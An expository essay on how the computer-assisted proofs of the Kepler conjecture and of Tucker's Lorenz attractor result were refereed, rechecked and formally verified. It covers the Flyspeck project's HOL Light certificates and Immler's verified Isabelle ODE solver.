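The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof to twelve referees. Gábor Fejes Tóth and Jeffrey Lagarias write in their *Guest Editors' Foreword* (2006) that most of the reviewing took place over three years in a seminar at Eötvös University in Budapest. The referees ran some computer experiments and checked selected assertions in detail. They also studied the assumptions and logic behind the programs, but did not read all of the code.

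Every assertion they tested was "essentially correct". However, the proof contains a large number of inequalities with little internal structure, and the two editors write that this "makes it hard for humans to check every step reliably". Understanding why one inequality holds helps little with the next, so spot checks are weak evidence. If one inequality in a thousand were false, a referee who tested a hundred at random would miss it nine times out of ten.

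Hales and colleagues also report that the referees only glanced at the Java program that listed the graphs, though it has more than 2,000 lines. Some of the ordinary mathematics was hard to check too. *Dense sphere packings* (2015), a review of a later book by Hales, mentions one difficult part, the proof that the rules for dividing space are consistent.

In 2003 the panel reported that it was "99% certain" of the proof of the Kepler conjecture but could not verify all of the computer calculations, according to *Formal proof completed for Kepler's conjecture on sphere packing*. Cambridge University Press's *Proving the Kepler Conjecture* recounts that the referees had checked many parts carefully and found no errors, but lacked the time or energy to check everything. Hales writes that they became exhausted and quit.

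The *Annals* published a shortened version of the proof in 2005, and *Discrete & Computational Geometry* published the full proof in 2006, nearly eight years after Ferguson and Hales submitted it. The editors of the *Annals* had planned to print a caveat with the paper but instead issued a general policy on computer-assisted proofs. Under this policy, referees might not check the computer part of a proof line by line, but they examine how the authors tried to prevent errors. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015) write in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that the proof was published without complete certification from the referees.

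### Rounding in the original code

Ferguson and Hales had taken the kind of precaution that the policy covers. Each wrote his own implementation of the interval algorithms, Ferguson in C and Hales in C++, and they compared the two to find bugs. Ferguson repeated many of the calculations with his code, though Hales and colleagues do not say that he repeated all of them.

To round outward, the code explicitly changes the processor's rounding direction in at least 400 places. Each change affects every floating-point operation until the next change. If a program selects upward rounding and then calls a routine that switches to downward rounding, an upper bound computed afterwards may be too low, and a false inequality can pass. To check a single line, a reader must therefore know which instruction last changed the direction, and that instruction may be far away in the program. Hales and colleagues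 add that compilers, libraries and even processors often fail to implement the IEEE standard correctly.

The code was also long. Hales's website holds more than 50,000 lines in several languages, and Ferguson's code has 137,000 lines, many of them duplicates. By comparison, the program in a later proof of the four-colour theorem has fewer than 3,000 lines of C.

Ferguson and Hales had run many separate programs thousands of times over four years. Some inequalities needed dozens of preparatory runs just to bound second derivatives. Hales gave each calculation a number, but readers cannot always use it to find the code. A search of the website for calculation 821707685, which the published proof cites, finds nothing. The computers of the time could barely handle the work, so Ferguson and Hales optimised the code heavily, and they often left no comments.

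### McLaughlin's rewritten code

In 2004 the project began to replace this code. Sean McLaughlin, who had studied under Hales, reworked all three bodies of computation and rewrote most of the code in Standard ML, a programming language with a formal definition, so that a program's meaning does not depend on the compiler. By 2008 a single program could run most of the calculations, at between half and twice the speed of the original.

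The main change was that McLaughlin's code does not set rounding directions itself. It uses generic interval operations, and the user chooses a library to carry them out. This could be a fast floating-point library for daily work, or MPFI, a slower library that the project considered more trustworthy, for important calculations. If an inequality passes with one library and fails with the other, either one library has a fault or one gives wider enclosures. This comparison was hard to make with the original code because the rounding instructions were scattered through it.

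Hales and colleagues report that the rewriting gave them "added confidence" in the original computations, but they do not name any bug that it uncovered. When they wrote, they were still organising and re-evaluating the thousands of computations in the proof, so they were not reporting a complete second run. The new program was not fully independent of the old one, because McLaughlin started from the existing code and worked with its author.

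### The gap in the main estimate

The most significant error found in the original proof was in the written argument, not the code, and concerns a theorem called the *main estimate*. To study the neighbours of a ball, Hales projects their centres onto a sphere around it and joins centres that lie close together. These lines divide the sphere into regions, and the main estimate bounds two quantities for each region.

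The proof deals with regions whose boundary is a simple polygon, a single closed loop that does not cross itself. But a region might surround a group of centres that no line connects to the boundary. Hales argued that one could slide the group, without changing its shape, until it was close enough to the boundary for a new line to join them. The slide leaves both quantities unchanged, so a bound that holds afterwards also held before.

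But the balls cannot overlap, so their centres must stay at least 2 apart. A centre on the island might reach a distance of exactly 2 from another centre while a line still ran between them. The slide would then have to stop before a new line could form, a case Hales had not considered.

The repair takes about thirteen pages and shows that the slide never gets stuck in this way. The proof is by contradiction and starts with two centres v and w that are exactly 2 apart with at least one line between them. The cases depend on how many lines pass through the triangle formed by v, w and the centre of the main ball, and on whether those lines share an endpoint. In one case, three lines share an endpoint, and their other endpoints lie between v and w as one turns around the axis from the main ball's centre to the shared endpoint. Interval calculations show that the two angles between neighbouring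 lines are each at least 0.7 radians, but that the whole angle from v to w is less than 1.4, which is a contradiction.

Hales was right that the main estimate can be reduced to simple polygons, but his proof of this was incomplete. A numerical test would have agreed with the claim and so could not have revealed the gap. No program checked the slide, so even two perfect programs would not have revealed it either. The referees also missed it. The gap came to light while Hales was writing a more detailed version of the text as a basis for the formal proof, because writing out every step meant giving a reason why the slide could always continue.

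The same paper lists other corrections, most of them minor. The original proof wrongly claimed that a bound followed directly from an earlier theorem, and the repair relies on six computer calculations. Hales also corrected some of the code, including misprints in the listings of inequalities.

### Recomputing the Lorenz data

*A Numerical Study of the Lorenz and Lorenz-Stenflo Systems* differs more from the computation it checks. It combines numerical integration with optimisation instead of using Tucker's interval enclosures, though it also uses a normal form near the origin. It stores the results in a graph and turns the existence of a strange attractor into a few questions about that graph. One way to do this is to let each node represent a small piece of the plane, with an arrow to every piece that the return map can reach from it. A trapping region is then a set of nodes that no arrow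 leaves. If each arrow also carries a growth factor, the growth condition becomes a condition on the products of these factors along paths.

The author describes the outcome as "a support for the conclusion" that the Lorenz attractor is strange, which is the right strength of claim for results without rigorous bounds. To prove that a return stays inside a region, one needs an upper bound on how far it reaches. An optimisation program usually reports the largest value that it has found, and the true maximum may be larger. The function

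x(1 − x) + 0.1/(1 + 10¹²(x − 0.503)²)

shows how large the difference can be. It has a very narrow peak at x = 0.503, where its value is almost 0.35. A program that evaluates it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1 finds a maximum of about 0.25 and concludes that the function stays below 0.3. Another person's program that uses the same points will agree with it, and both are wrong. An interval program cannot miss the peak, because the enclosure on any box that contains 0.503 must include the value there.

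The Lorenz return map has no such artificial peak, but it changes very quickly near the line Γ. Under Tucker's formula for the cube around the origin, with r = 0.1, a solution that enters at x₁ = 10⁻⁶ leaves at a height of about 0.0075. The height falls towards 0 as x₁ does, so two solutions that enter less than a millionth apart can leave at heights that differ by almost the width of one of Tucker's grid squares. Ordinary sampling can easily miss what happens between two such solutions. A normal form helps because it describes the motion with a formula.

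The agreement is still evidence, because a computation by such different methods is less likely to repeat Tucker's mistakes than the comparison program he wrote himself. But an enclosure that is slightly too narrow in one square could go unnoticed, because the difference might be smaller than the unknown error of the numerical integration.

### Faults that two programs share

Either interval program for the Kepler inequalities would be enough for the computational part of the proof if it were correct. Two such programs therefore give more protection than one rigorous program and a numerical estimate, provided that they fail independently. If Ferguson typed a wrong index in his C code, Hales was unlikely to make the same mistake at the same place in his C++ code, so their results would probably differ.

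A second program gives less protection against faults that it shares with the first. Suppose each program has a 2 per cent chance of accepting a false inequality because of its own coding slips, and there is a 1 per cent chance that both use the same wrong formula. If the slips are independent, the chance that they lead both programs to accept the inequality is only 0.04 per cent. Writing more programs from the same formula does not reduce the 1 per cent chance that the formula is wrong.

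Ferguson's and Hales's programs used the same algorithms, worked towards the same list of inequalities, and relied on the processor to round in the direction they had set. If the list contained an inequality that was true but weaker than the text required, both programs would correctly prove it, and the theorem would still not follow. McLaughlin's exchangeable libraries can expose a fault in one library, but not a wrong formula in the code that calls them.

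Rewriting a program from the published text makes it more independent of the old code, but the text may contain misprints and omissions. According to the list of corrections, the printed proof gives one constant as 0.2274 instead of 0.02274, and the journal version accidentally omits the definition of another quantity. A programmer working from that text alone would have used a constant ten times too large and had to guess the missing definition. Copying from the old code avoids these problems but can carry over its mistakes.

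Two programs can give different outputs and both be correct for their purpose. Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow rewrote the Java program in the proof assistant Isabelle and obtained 2,771 graphs instead of 5,128. The original list was complete, but it contained duplicates and some graphs that did not meet all the conditions. Extra graphs only give the linear programs more cases to rule out, whereas a missing graph could leave a counterexample undetected.

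Comparing outputs also tests only the code that runs. The formal work uncovered a bug in the part of the Java program that exploits symmetry. Hales and colleagues report that the faulty code did not run in the original proof, so the list of graphs was correct, and a second program would have confirmed it. When Hales changed the conditions for the new version of the proof, the bug took effect, and an early draft missed two graphs.

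## The formal check of the Kepler inequalities

In January 2003, Hales announced a project to prove the Kepler conjecture again, this time inside proof assistants. He called it Flyspeck, which contains the initials of "formal proof of Kepler", and the project finished in August 2014. Hales and colleagues report that HOL Light takes about five hours to check the main statement, which assumes the results of three large computations. Two of those computations take less than a day each. The third, which checks the nearly one thousand inequalities, took about 5,000 hours of processor time.

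### What the inequalities look like

Almost every inequality involves one or more functions of at most six variables, which range over a box. The proof must show that at every point of the box, at least one of the functions is negative. The formulas combine the basic operations with square roots, sines, cosines and inverse trigonometric functions.

One of the simplest inequalities, number 4717061266, involves only a polynomial Δ. Its six variables are the squares of the edge lengths of a tetrahedron, and Δ is 144 times the square of the tetrahedron's volume. The inequality is Δ > 0 when all six edge lengths lie between 2 and 2.52, so six such lengths never give a flat tetrahedron. Harder inequalities bound the angle between two faces of a tetrahedron. The formula for this angle involves the arctangent of one polynomial divided by the square root of another.

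The project handles regions that are not boxes by using claims with several functions. Suppose the proof needs f < 0 only at points where g ≥ 0. A program can prove that f < 0 or g < 0 at every point of the box, and it can settle each small piece with whichever function is easier there. In some cases a function is undefined at some points of the box, and another function has to be negative there.

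### A bound from derivatives

Hales and colleagues write that plain interval arithmetic could in theory prove all these inequalities by cutting their domains into small enough boxes, but that some would need an enormous number of boxes. Both the original C++ code and the formal check therefore use a bound based on Taylor's theorem.

Take a function f of one variable on [a, b]. Let y be the midpoint and w half the width. For every x in the interval, Taylor's theorem gives a point ξ between x and y with

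f(x) = f(y) + f′(y)(x − y) + ½f″(ξ)(x − y)².

The position of ξ is unknown, but it lies in [a, b]. If M is at least as large as |f″| everywhere on [a, b], then M also covers the value at ξ. The distance from x to y is at most w, so

f(x) ≤ f(y) + |f′(y)|w + ½Mw².

Subtracting the last two terms from f(y) instead of adding them gives a lower bound. The program evaluates f and f′ only at the point y, where the dependency problem hardly matters. It encloses only f″ over the whole interval, and it multiplies that enclosure by w², which is small on a small box.

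For several variables, the bound has one term for each first partial derivative and one for each pair of variables:

f(x) ≤ f(y) + Σᵢ |fᵢ(y)|wᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ.

Here fᵢ is the partial derivative in the i-th variable, wᵢ is half the width of the box in that direction, and Mᵢⱼ bounds the size of a second partial derivative over the box. With six variables, the program must compute one value, six first derivatives and 21 different second derivatives. This is a lot of work for one box, but halving all six sides would produce 64 boxes.

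Solovyev and Hales try the bound on x − arctan x over [0, 1], where plain intervals give an upper end of 1. At y = 0.5 the function is at most 0.04 and its derivative at most 0.21, and the second derivative is at most 2 in size over the interval. The bound is therefore

0.04 + 0.21 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 0.395.

The function's true maximum is about 0.215. Plain intervals need four pieces to prove that the function stays below 0.4, and the gap between plain intervals and the Taylor bound widens as the margin gets smaller. To prove a bound of 0.22 by repeated halving, plain intervals need 13 pieces, the smallest of width 1/128, while the Taylor bound needs three: [0, 1/2], [1/2, 3/4] and [3/4, 1].

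Solovyev and Hales print the second derivative in this example with the wrong sign, and Hales and colleagues repeat the error in a similar example on the interval [1, 2]. The error doesn't affect the bound, which uses only the absolute value of the second derivative. In HOL Light, a formula for a derivative must itself be proved, so the same error would have stopped the proof.

Other methods can do better on some polynomials. One of them rewrites a polynomial as a weighted sum of Bernstein polynomials and uses the coefficients of the sum to bound the polynomial's values. Solovyev and Hales compare their tool with a version of this method in the proof assistant PVS. On a test with seven variables, their tool took 7 seconds and the PVS version took 160, but on a test with three variables, their tool took 26 seconds and the PVS version took 10. The Bernstein method does not work very well for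 inequalities that contain special functions and many variables, as many of the Kepler inequalities do.

### The search and its certificate

An ordinary program first searches for a way to prove the inequality, and HOL Light then carries out the proof the program found. The search program began as a translation of the C++ code into OCaml, the language HOL Light is written in. At first it returned only yes or no, so Solovyev and Hales changed it to return a tree of the steps that worked.

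To prove f < 0 on a box, the search program proceeds as follows:

1. It computes Taylor bounds for f. If the upper bound is below 0, it records a pass. If the lower bound is 0 or more, the inequality is false on this box and the search fails.
2. If the bounds settle nothing, it encloses the first partial derivatives. If one of them has a fixed sign, the program keeps only the face of the box where f is largest and continues there.
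3. If none has a fixed sign, it encloses the second partial derivatives. Suppose the second derivative in one variable is never negative. Then f curves upward in that direction, and its largest value along any line in that direction lies at one of the two ends. The program continues with the two opposite faces.
4. If this fails too, it cuts the longest side in half and continues with both halves.

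The search can also fail because of rounding or because the boxes become too small. If it succeeds, the tree contains these kinds of entry:

| Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Result_pass | The bounds prove f < 0 on this box |
| Result_mono | f only rises or only falls in certain variables, so continue on one face |
| Result_glue | Continue with two smaller boxes, either halves or opposite faces, and combine the results |
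| Result_pass_mono | As Result_mono, but boxes on the other side of the face already cover it |
| Result_ref | The claim follows from a result earlier in the list |

### A shortcut that can go in a circle

The entry Result_pass_mono saves the most work and needs the most care. If f never falls as one variable grows, its largest values over a box lie on the face where that variable is largest. If this face is in the interior of the original region, the boxes on its other side also contain it, so the program can skip checking the face, provided that it proves the inequality on those boxes in some other way.

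Solovyev and Hales show what can go wrong using the function −x² − 1 on [−1, 1], cut into [−1, 0] and [0, 1]. On the left half the derivative, −2x, is at least 0, so the function is largest at x = 0, and the program defers checking that point to the right half. On the right half the derivative is at most 0, so the function is again largest at x = 0, and the program defers the check to the left half. It then reports success without having computed the value at 0.

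The claim in this example happens to be true, since −x² − 1 is always negative. But the same reasoning would accept the false claim that 0.5 − x² is negative on [−1, 1]. Its derivative is also −2x, and its value at 0 is 0.5.

To prevent this, the program accepts a function as rising if the derivative is at least 0, but as falling only if the derivative is strictly below 0. For two neighbouring boxes, the program can then no longer defer the check of their common boundary from each box to the other, because the derivative there would have to be both at least 0 and below 0. In the example, the right half contains the point 0, where the derivative is exactly 0, so the program cannot use the shortcut on that half and has to examine the function there directly.

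The inequality x(1 − x) < 0.3 on [0, 1], which needed eight leaves with plain intervals, shows how the steps work together. The program looks for a proof that f(x) = x(1 − x) − 0.3 is negative:

- On [0, 1] the Taylor bound is 0.2, the derivative 1 − 2x changes sign and the second derivative is −2, so the program cuts the interval.
- On [0, 1/2] the Taylor bound is 0.075, which is not good enough. But the derivative lies in [0, 1], so f is largest at 1/2. The program leaves this point to the right half.
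- On [1/2, 1] the bound is again 0.075. The derivative lies in [−1, 0], which is not strictly below 0, so the program has to cut.
- On [1/2, 3/4] the bound is −0.01875, and on [3/4, 1] it is −0.08125. Both pass.

The tree has three leaves instead of eight. HOL Light cannot use it yet, because the entry for [0, 1/2] does not identify the result that covers the point 1/2. Another program turns the tree into a list in which every entry refers only to earlier ones. The first entry is for the right half, with its two passes. The second is for the left half and refers to the first for the value at 1/2. The last entry combines the two halves.

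This ordering also prevents a circular argument from producing a false theorem in HOL Light. If each half relied on the other, neither could be proved first, so the conversion could not start. With the formal check, the strict rule only prevents wasted searches, but a program that just answers yes or no has no other protection against a false yes.

A few of the inequalities become equalities at a corner of the box. As in the 1998 proof, derivatives of fixed sign also settle these cases. Hales and colleagues use them only in a small neighbourhood of that corner and prove a strict inequality on the rest of the box.

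The same idea proves x(1 − x) ≤ 0.25, which cutting alone cannot prove. If the interval is cut at 1/2, the function never falls on the left half and never rises on the right half, so its maximum on each half is at 1/2, where its value is exactly 0.25.

### Arithmetic made of theorems

HOL Light replays the list from the first entry to the last. For each pass, it proves that f is negative at every point of the box. For each cut, it applies a theorem that if f is negative on two boxes, f is negative on their union. The last step yields the original inequality as a theorem.

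Solovyev and Hales first had to prove the underlying mathematics in HOL Light. The standard library already contained Taylor's theorem for one variable, and they added a theory of partial derivatives, a proof that the order of differentiation does not matter, and Taylor's theorem for several variables with a second-order error term.

The check uses floating-point numbers that Solovyev and Hales defined inside HOL Light, with a limited number of digits, instead of the processor's floating-point operations. Every operation on these numbers produces an inequality as a theorem. With one decimal digit, for example, the upward-rounded product of 0.5 and 0.5 would come with a proof that 0.5 × 0.5 ≤ 0.3. A rounding mistake of the kind that could have affected the original C++ code would require a proof that 0.5 × 0.5 ≤ 0.2, which the kernel would not accept.

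This safety makes arithmetic slow, because a single multiplication becomes a chain of logical steps. HOL Light normally writes whole numbers in base 2. Solovyev and Hales let the user choose a larger base, which makes the numbers shorter, and they used 200 in their tests. By their formulas, base 200 makes additions about 7.6 times faster and multiplications about 58 times faster. They also store the results of basic operations so that HOL Light does not have to prove them again.

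Extra information in the certificate speeds up the formal check in two more ways. First, the search program also tries plain interval arithmetic, which takes less computation than a Taylor bound, and marks the boxes where it suffices. Second, Solovyev and Hales wrote an ordinary program that imitates the formal arithmetic digit for digit but runs much faster because it proves nothing. It tries different precisions on each box and records the smallest one that works, which HOL Light then uses.

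None of these additions has to be correct for the theorem to be true. If a bug in the imitation results in too few digits, the formal enclosure will be too wide and the proof for that box will fail. Adams, in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (2016), counts 25,000 lines of code in the procedure that proves the inequalities. All of it is outside the kernel, which is a few hundred lines long.

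### The forecast

When Solovyev and Hales described the tool, the project had 985 inequalities. The C++ program could check all of them in nine or ten hours. It needed less than 10 seconds for 683 of them and less than 100 seconds for 911. HOL Light had checked 130, mostly easy ones.

To see how much slower the formal check was, they timed inequalities that the C++ program could prove in under a second and that involved only one function. For 57 of these the C++ time was too short to measure. The others gave the following totals, in seconds:

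| C++ time per inequality | Inequalities | C++ total | HOL Light total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 ms | 35 | 1.134 | 3,854 | 3,400 |
| 101–500 ms | 11 | 3.944 | 10,451 | 2,650 |
| 501–700 ms | 14 | 8.423 | 28,705 | 3,410 |
| 701–1000 ms | 9 | 7.274 | 16,688 | 2,290 |

The HOL Light figures leave out preparation, such as searching for the certificate and choosing the precision. For very easy inequalities, preparation takes nearly all the time. Proving that Δ > 0 took 27.1 seconds in total, of which the formal proof took a quarter of a second. For harder inequalities, the formal proof takes most of the time. The hardest one in the tests, a lower bound on an angle between two faces, took 8 seconds in C++ and more than four hours in HOL Light.

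Solovyev and Hales put the overall ratio at about 3,000 and predicted that checking everything on one computer would take more than four years. These figures are slightly inconsistent, since nine hours multiplied by 3,000 is 27,000 hours, or about three years. Four years corresponds to a ratio of about 4,000, the upper end of their range.

The estimate also rested on a very small sample. The C++ program took about half a minute in total to check the timed inequalities, less than a thousandth of its full run. The slowdown could differ for inequalities a hundred times harder, since they might need more digits or depend more on the shortcuts.

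### From forecast to result

The full check ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud service in July and August 2014. It took about 5,000 processor-hours, roughly 500 times as long as the C++ program.

Solovyev and Hales had listed three improvements they still wanted to make. One was to stop computing second-derivative bounds on small boxes and instead reuse the bounds from larger boxes that contain them. A reused bound is still valid. It may be much too loose, but this matters little because its contribution to the result scales with w². If w is 0.01, doubling a bound of 2 adds only 0.0001 to the result. Bounding second derivatives takes a lot of computation for many functions, so the saving could be large.

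Another idea was to prove similar inequalities together. Many of the Kepler inequalities share the same box and some of the same expressions, such as the angle between two faces. If HOL Light bounds each shared expression only once on each small box, proving the group might take little longer than proving its hardest inequality.

The third improvement was support for claims with several functions. The project needed it to finish, because many of the inequalities have this form. Solovyev and Hales expected it to be easy. The search program only has to record which function is negative on each leaf, and HOL Light has to combine results about different functions when it joins two boxes. The 2014 version did record which function to use.

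The full run also used compiled versions of HOL Light, whereas users normally run its proof scripts in OCaml's interactive environment. The tool came from Solovyev's doctoral thesis, *Formal Computations and Methods* (2013), which was complete by the time of the forecast. Hales and colleagues do not say whether they made the first two planned improvements, or how much of the speed-up came from compilation, faster machines or an unrepresentative sample.

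Processor-hours are an imprecise measure. In October 2014 the project repeated the whole check on 60 processors at Radboud University and got identical results, but this run used about 9,370 processor-hours, nearly twice as many as the first. A second run of the same software can reveal a hardware fault or a corrupted file, but it would repeat any mistake in the software.

### Cutting the work and putting it back together

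Checking the inequalities one after another would have taken about seven months. The Flyspeck project checked them in parallel on 32 processor cores, which took about 156 hours, or six and a half days, according to its *AnnouncingCompletion* (2014).

Some inequalities were too large to treat as single jobs. The C++ program took 100 seconds or more on each of 74 inequalities. If the formal check took 500 times as long, 100 seconds would become about 14 hours, and at the predicted ratio of 3,000 it would become more than three days. A few very hard inequalities could have kept one core busy long after the others had finished, so the project cut the boxes in advance. This turned several hundred inequalities into more than 23,000 smaller ones, which took about 13 minutes each on average.

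Adams reports that the check ran in about 600 separate sessions of HOL Light. This created a new risk, unrelated to intervals or rounding. If someone forgot to submit one of the 23,000 pieces, or a job crashed unnoticed, every theorem in the output would still be correct, but together they would not prove the inequality on the whole box. In the eight-leaf proof of x(1 − x) < 0.3, for example, omitting the leaf [0, 1/4] would leave the inequality unproved on a quarter of the interval.

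The project had HOL Light put the pieces back together to prove that they covered every box, since counting the output files would not have proved it. HOL Light joined neighbouring boxes with the same theorem that it uses for ordinary cuts, until it had recovered each original inequality. If a piece is missing, HOL Light cannot prove the statement about the union, and the reassembly stops. The reassembly succeeded and produced a single theorem, the_nonlinear_inequalities, which is exactly the statement that the main proof assumes. The code that generates this theorem is in the Flyspeck project's *text_formalization* directory.

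To join the pieces, one final session of HOL Light had to use theorems from hundreds of others. A session normally accepts only theorems that its own kernel has proved, so the final session would have had to repeat all 5,000 hours of work. Hales and colleagues therefore built a modified version of HOL Light that accepts a theorem from another session without its proof.

Importing a theorem from another session is risky because a symbol may have different meanings in the two sessions. If one session defined Δ with a plus sign where another had a minus sign, "Δ > 0" would look the same in both but would be a different claim. When a session exports a theorem, it therefore writes out the statement, the definitions of all the symbols involved, traced back to the kernel, and the axioms and types on which the theorem depends. It then computes a short fingerprint of this text with MD5, a standard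 hash function, and saves it to disk. The modified HOL Light accepts the theorem only if the corresponding text in the importing session has a fingerprint that matches one on disk.

The project used this version only to assemble the inequalities. The import step still adds to the trusted base of an ordinary HOL Light proof, and Hales and colleagues advise anyone auditing the proof to examine that step.

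### What the project did not verify

The formal proof follows a new version of the argument, which Hales wrote for the purpose and published as a book. The new version divides space by different rules, due to Christian Marchal, that are easier to formalise. It also replaces many laborious arguments with computer calculations, whereas in the 1998 proof Ferguson and Hales did as much as they could by hand and calculated only what remained.

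Hales and colleagues therefore say they cannot claim to have verified the original proof or its computer code. The project corrected the gap in the main estimate and hundreds of small errors in the proof.

The inequalities also changed. Edge lengths ran from 2 to 2.51 in the example from the original proof, but often run from 2 to 2.52 in the formal project. An inequality that holds on the larger box also holds on the smaller one. But the new argument also needs different inequalities, so HOL Light's theorem about the new list does not establish whether every inequality on the old list is true.

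The project also did not prove that any program for checking inequalities is correct. As Adams points out, it formalised the program's results, not the program itself. For the graphs, by contrast, Bauer and Nipkow proved in Isabelle that the program finds every graph it should. A correctness proof covers all future runs of a program, but with certificates each new inequality needs its own certificate and formal replay. The old C++ code is still in the Flyspeck project's repository, in a directory of informal programs that the formal proof does not require.

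The successful run is still some evidence for the old method, because the formal search started from the C++ code, uses the same Taylor bounds and found certificates that HOL Light accepted. But the formal check replaced the hundreds of instructions that change the direction of rounding, which were the hardest part of the old code to inspect, so it cannot show that they were right.

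## The formal check of the Lorenz computation

For the Lorenz attractor, Fabian Immler proved in Isabelle that a solver for differential equations always returns valid enclosures, and then ran the solver on data from Tucker's program. For the Kepler inequalities, by contrast, HOL Light proved each inequality separately, and nobody proved the search program correct.

The bugs in Tucker's program were one reason for a formal check, and errors found elsewhere were another. Immler (2018), in *A Verified ODE Solver and Smale's 14th Problem*, mentions bugs that other researchers found in supposedly rigorous numerical programs, and a flaw that Florian Bünger found in the mathematics behind a technique used by a rigorous solver. Completing a correctness proof would require removing such a flaw.

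### One proof for every run

The user gives Immler's solver a set of starting points, a set of arrows at those points and a target plane. If the solver returns a result, that result contains the point where each solution reaches the plane and the arrow that each starting arrow becomes there. Immler proved this for any differential equation the solver can express, in any number of dimensions. The theorem does not guarantee that the solver will finish, but a proof about the Lorenz equations only needs runs that finished.

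Immler requires only that each part of the solver keep the enclosures valid, meaning that they contain the true values. When the solver cuts a set in two, the pieces must together cover the set, but they may overlap or extend beyond it. When it tests whether two sets are disjoint, it may return yes only if they are, but it may return no whenever the result is uncertain. The rules for choosing the step size may return any number, because a bad choice can make the solver slow or its enclosures too wide to be useful but cannot make them wrong.

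Isabelle translates the verified algorithm into Standard ML, and the compiled program does the arithmetic. Numbers have the form m × 2ᵉ, with integers m and e of unlimited size, so the solver does not depend on the processor's rounding direction. Solovyev and Hales's tool instead performs every addition as a chain of steps in the kernel. Immler's approach is faster but requires trust in the translation and the compiler.

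Replaying certificates would have suited this problem less well than it suited the Kepler inequalities. A certificate for an inequality lets the checker skip the boxes that failed. When a program follows a flow, each enclosure is the starting point for the next, so a checker would have to recompute almost every step. If replay took 500 times as long as the C++ program, as in the final Kepler run, Tucker's 30 hours would become about 15,000, though this is only a rough guess because the two computations are very different.

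Changing a verified program can mean changing its proof, whereas a certificate checker can check certificates from any search program, even one that has been rewritten. Immler reduced this problem by proving most of the solver correct without fixing the kind of enclosure, so using a different kind requires proving only that its basic operations are valid.

### Affine forms in place of intervals

Tucker's program encloses sets in upright rectangles. Immler's solver uses *affine forms*, which represent a quantity as a central value plus multiples of unknowns between −1 and 1. A number x in [0, 2] becomes 1 + ε, and x − x becomes (1 + ε) − (1 + ε) = 0. Both occurrences of x share the same ε, so the dependency problem disappears in this example.

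Multiplication is less exact. The solver keeps the terms that contain a single unknown and replaces the products of unknowns with one new unknown, whose coefficient is large enough to cover them. For x in [0, 1], x is 0.5 + 0.5ε and 1 − x is 0.5 − 0.5ε. Their product becomes 0.25 + 0.25ε′, which has an upper bound of 0.5, whereas plain intervals give an upper bound of 1. With affine forms, the proof that x(1 − x) < 0.3 needs four leaves of width 1/4 instead of eight.

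Several affine forms that share unknowns can describe a slanted set. A square with corners at (±1, ±1) is the set of points (ε₁, ε₂), and after a turn of 45 degrees it is the set of points

((ε₁ − ε₂)/√2, (ε₁ + ε₂)/√2).

This is exactly the turned square, so twenty such turns add no width apart from rounding. Some wrapping remains because affine forms describe only flat-sided, symmetric shapes, and the solver still has to cut a set that the flow bends strongly. Each multiplication also adds unknowns, so the solver regularly merges the small ones and loses the connections they recorded.

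The solver also replaces Tucker's Euler method with a Runge–Kutta method, which uses the velocity at two points in each step. In the earlier example, x starts in [1, 2], its rate of change is −x, and the time step is 0.1. Tucker's method of following the endpoints gave [0.9, 1.82]. The Runge–Kutta formula multiplies x by 0.905, which turns 1.5 + 0.5ε into 1.3575 + 0.4525ε. The solver then adds an enclosure of the method's error, here about [−0.00034, −0.00013]. The result is about [0.9046, 1.8099], close to the true range of about [0.9048, 1.8097], and the solver did not have to treat the endpoints separately.

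To follow the arrows, the solver combines the three coordinates and the nine partial derivatives of the flow into one differential equation for twelve numbers. At the target plane, it corrects the derivatives so that the arrows lie in the plane.

Immler chose these methods partly because they were practical to verify. *Taylor models*, which enclose a quantity using a polynomial and an error bound, can describe curved sets but are harder to formalise.

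### Planes set by hand

Tucker's program moves each rectangle from one plane to a nearby one at every step. Immler's solver lets sets move freely through space and stops them only at a few intermediate planes, which he chose by hand for some of the starting rectangles. These planes lie at about x₃ = 27, x₃ = 30 and x₃ = 0.1, and at x₁ = ±5, ±1.5, ±1, ±0.75 and ±0.1.

At an intermediate plane, the solver collects the pieces that have arrived, many of which overlap. It covers them with one axis-aligned box, then repeatedly splits this box and shrinks the parts. This avoids following the same points repeatedly, but it discards the orientation of the sets and so makes the enclosure wider. Too many planes therefore make the solver slower and less precise.

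The choice of planes does not affect the correctness theorem, but the solver must ensure that a set on its way to one plane does not cross a later one too early. Otherwise the solver could miss the first crossing and return the wrong point.

### The test on each record

Immler started from Tucker's published output, a file of 7,258 lines, so he did not have to find a trapping region himself. He merged lines and slightly loosened some of the bounds to allow for differences between the two programs' enclosures. This left 400 records for the upper branch of the region. The changes do not weaken the proof, because it works with any region that has suitable cones and growth factors.

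The 400 records are therefore a kind of certificate. If Tucker's program had computed them wrongly, the test would fail, so these facts no longer depend on his program being correct. But the records do not include the intermediate steps and cuts, so the verified solver must recompute them.

Each record contains a rectangle in the plane x₃ = 27, the two angles that bound its cone, and the range of grid positions to which the rectangle should return. It also contains two lower bounds on growth, one for returns that start in the rectangle and one for returns that end there. A final entry indicates whether the solutions pass through the cube around the origin.

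A cone contains arrows of every length, but the solver needs a bounded set. It therefore follows only the arrows whose tips lie on the line segment joining the tips of two arrows of length 1, one along each edge of the cone. For a cone from 0 to 10 degrees, this segment runs from (1, 0) to about (0.985, 0.174). Every other arrow in the cone is a multiple of one of these, and since the derivative is linear, its image is the same multiple of that arrow's image. None of the arrows on the segment is longer than 1, so if their images have length at least 0.68, the derivative multiplies each arrow's length by at least 0.68.

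The test on one record has three steps:

1. The solver follows the rectangle and the arrows until they return to the plane.
2. It cuts the returned set along the edges of the listed rectangles, so that each piece lies in only one of them.
3. For each piece, it looks for a record in the expected range whose rectangle contains the piece and whose cone contains the arrows. The arrows must also be at least as long as both growth bounds require, the starting record's bound for departures and the landing record's bound for arrivals.

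The article and the thesis both print the cone test with the starting record's angles instead of the landing record's. This must be a misprint, because Immler proved in Isabelle that the arrows lie in the landing record's cone, and that would not follow from the printed test.

All 400 records passed.

### Running time and size

The run took 6 hours and 33 minutes on a machine with 22 cores and used about 132 processor-hours, or roughly 20 minutes per record. Tucker's C++ program took a little over 30 hours on a different machine. The verified solver therefore used less than five times as much processor time, whereas the factor for the Kepler inequalities was about 500. This ratio understates the slowdown from verification, because Immler's solver uses better enclosures and a better step formula than Tucker's. Immler found it about ten to a hundred times slower than comparable unverified solvers,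 partly because it does not use the processor's floating-point numbers.

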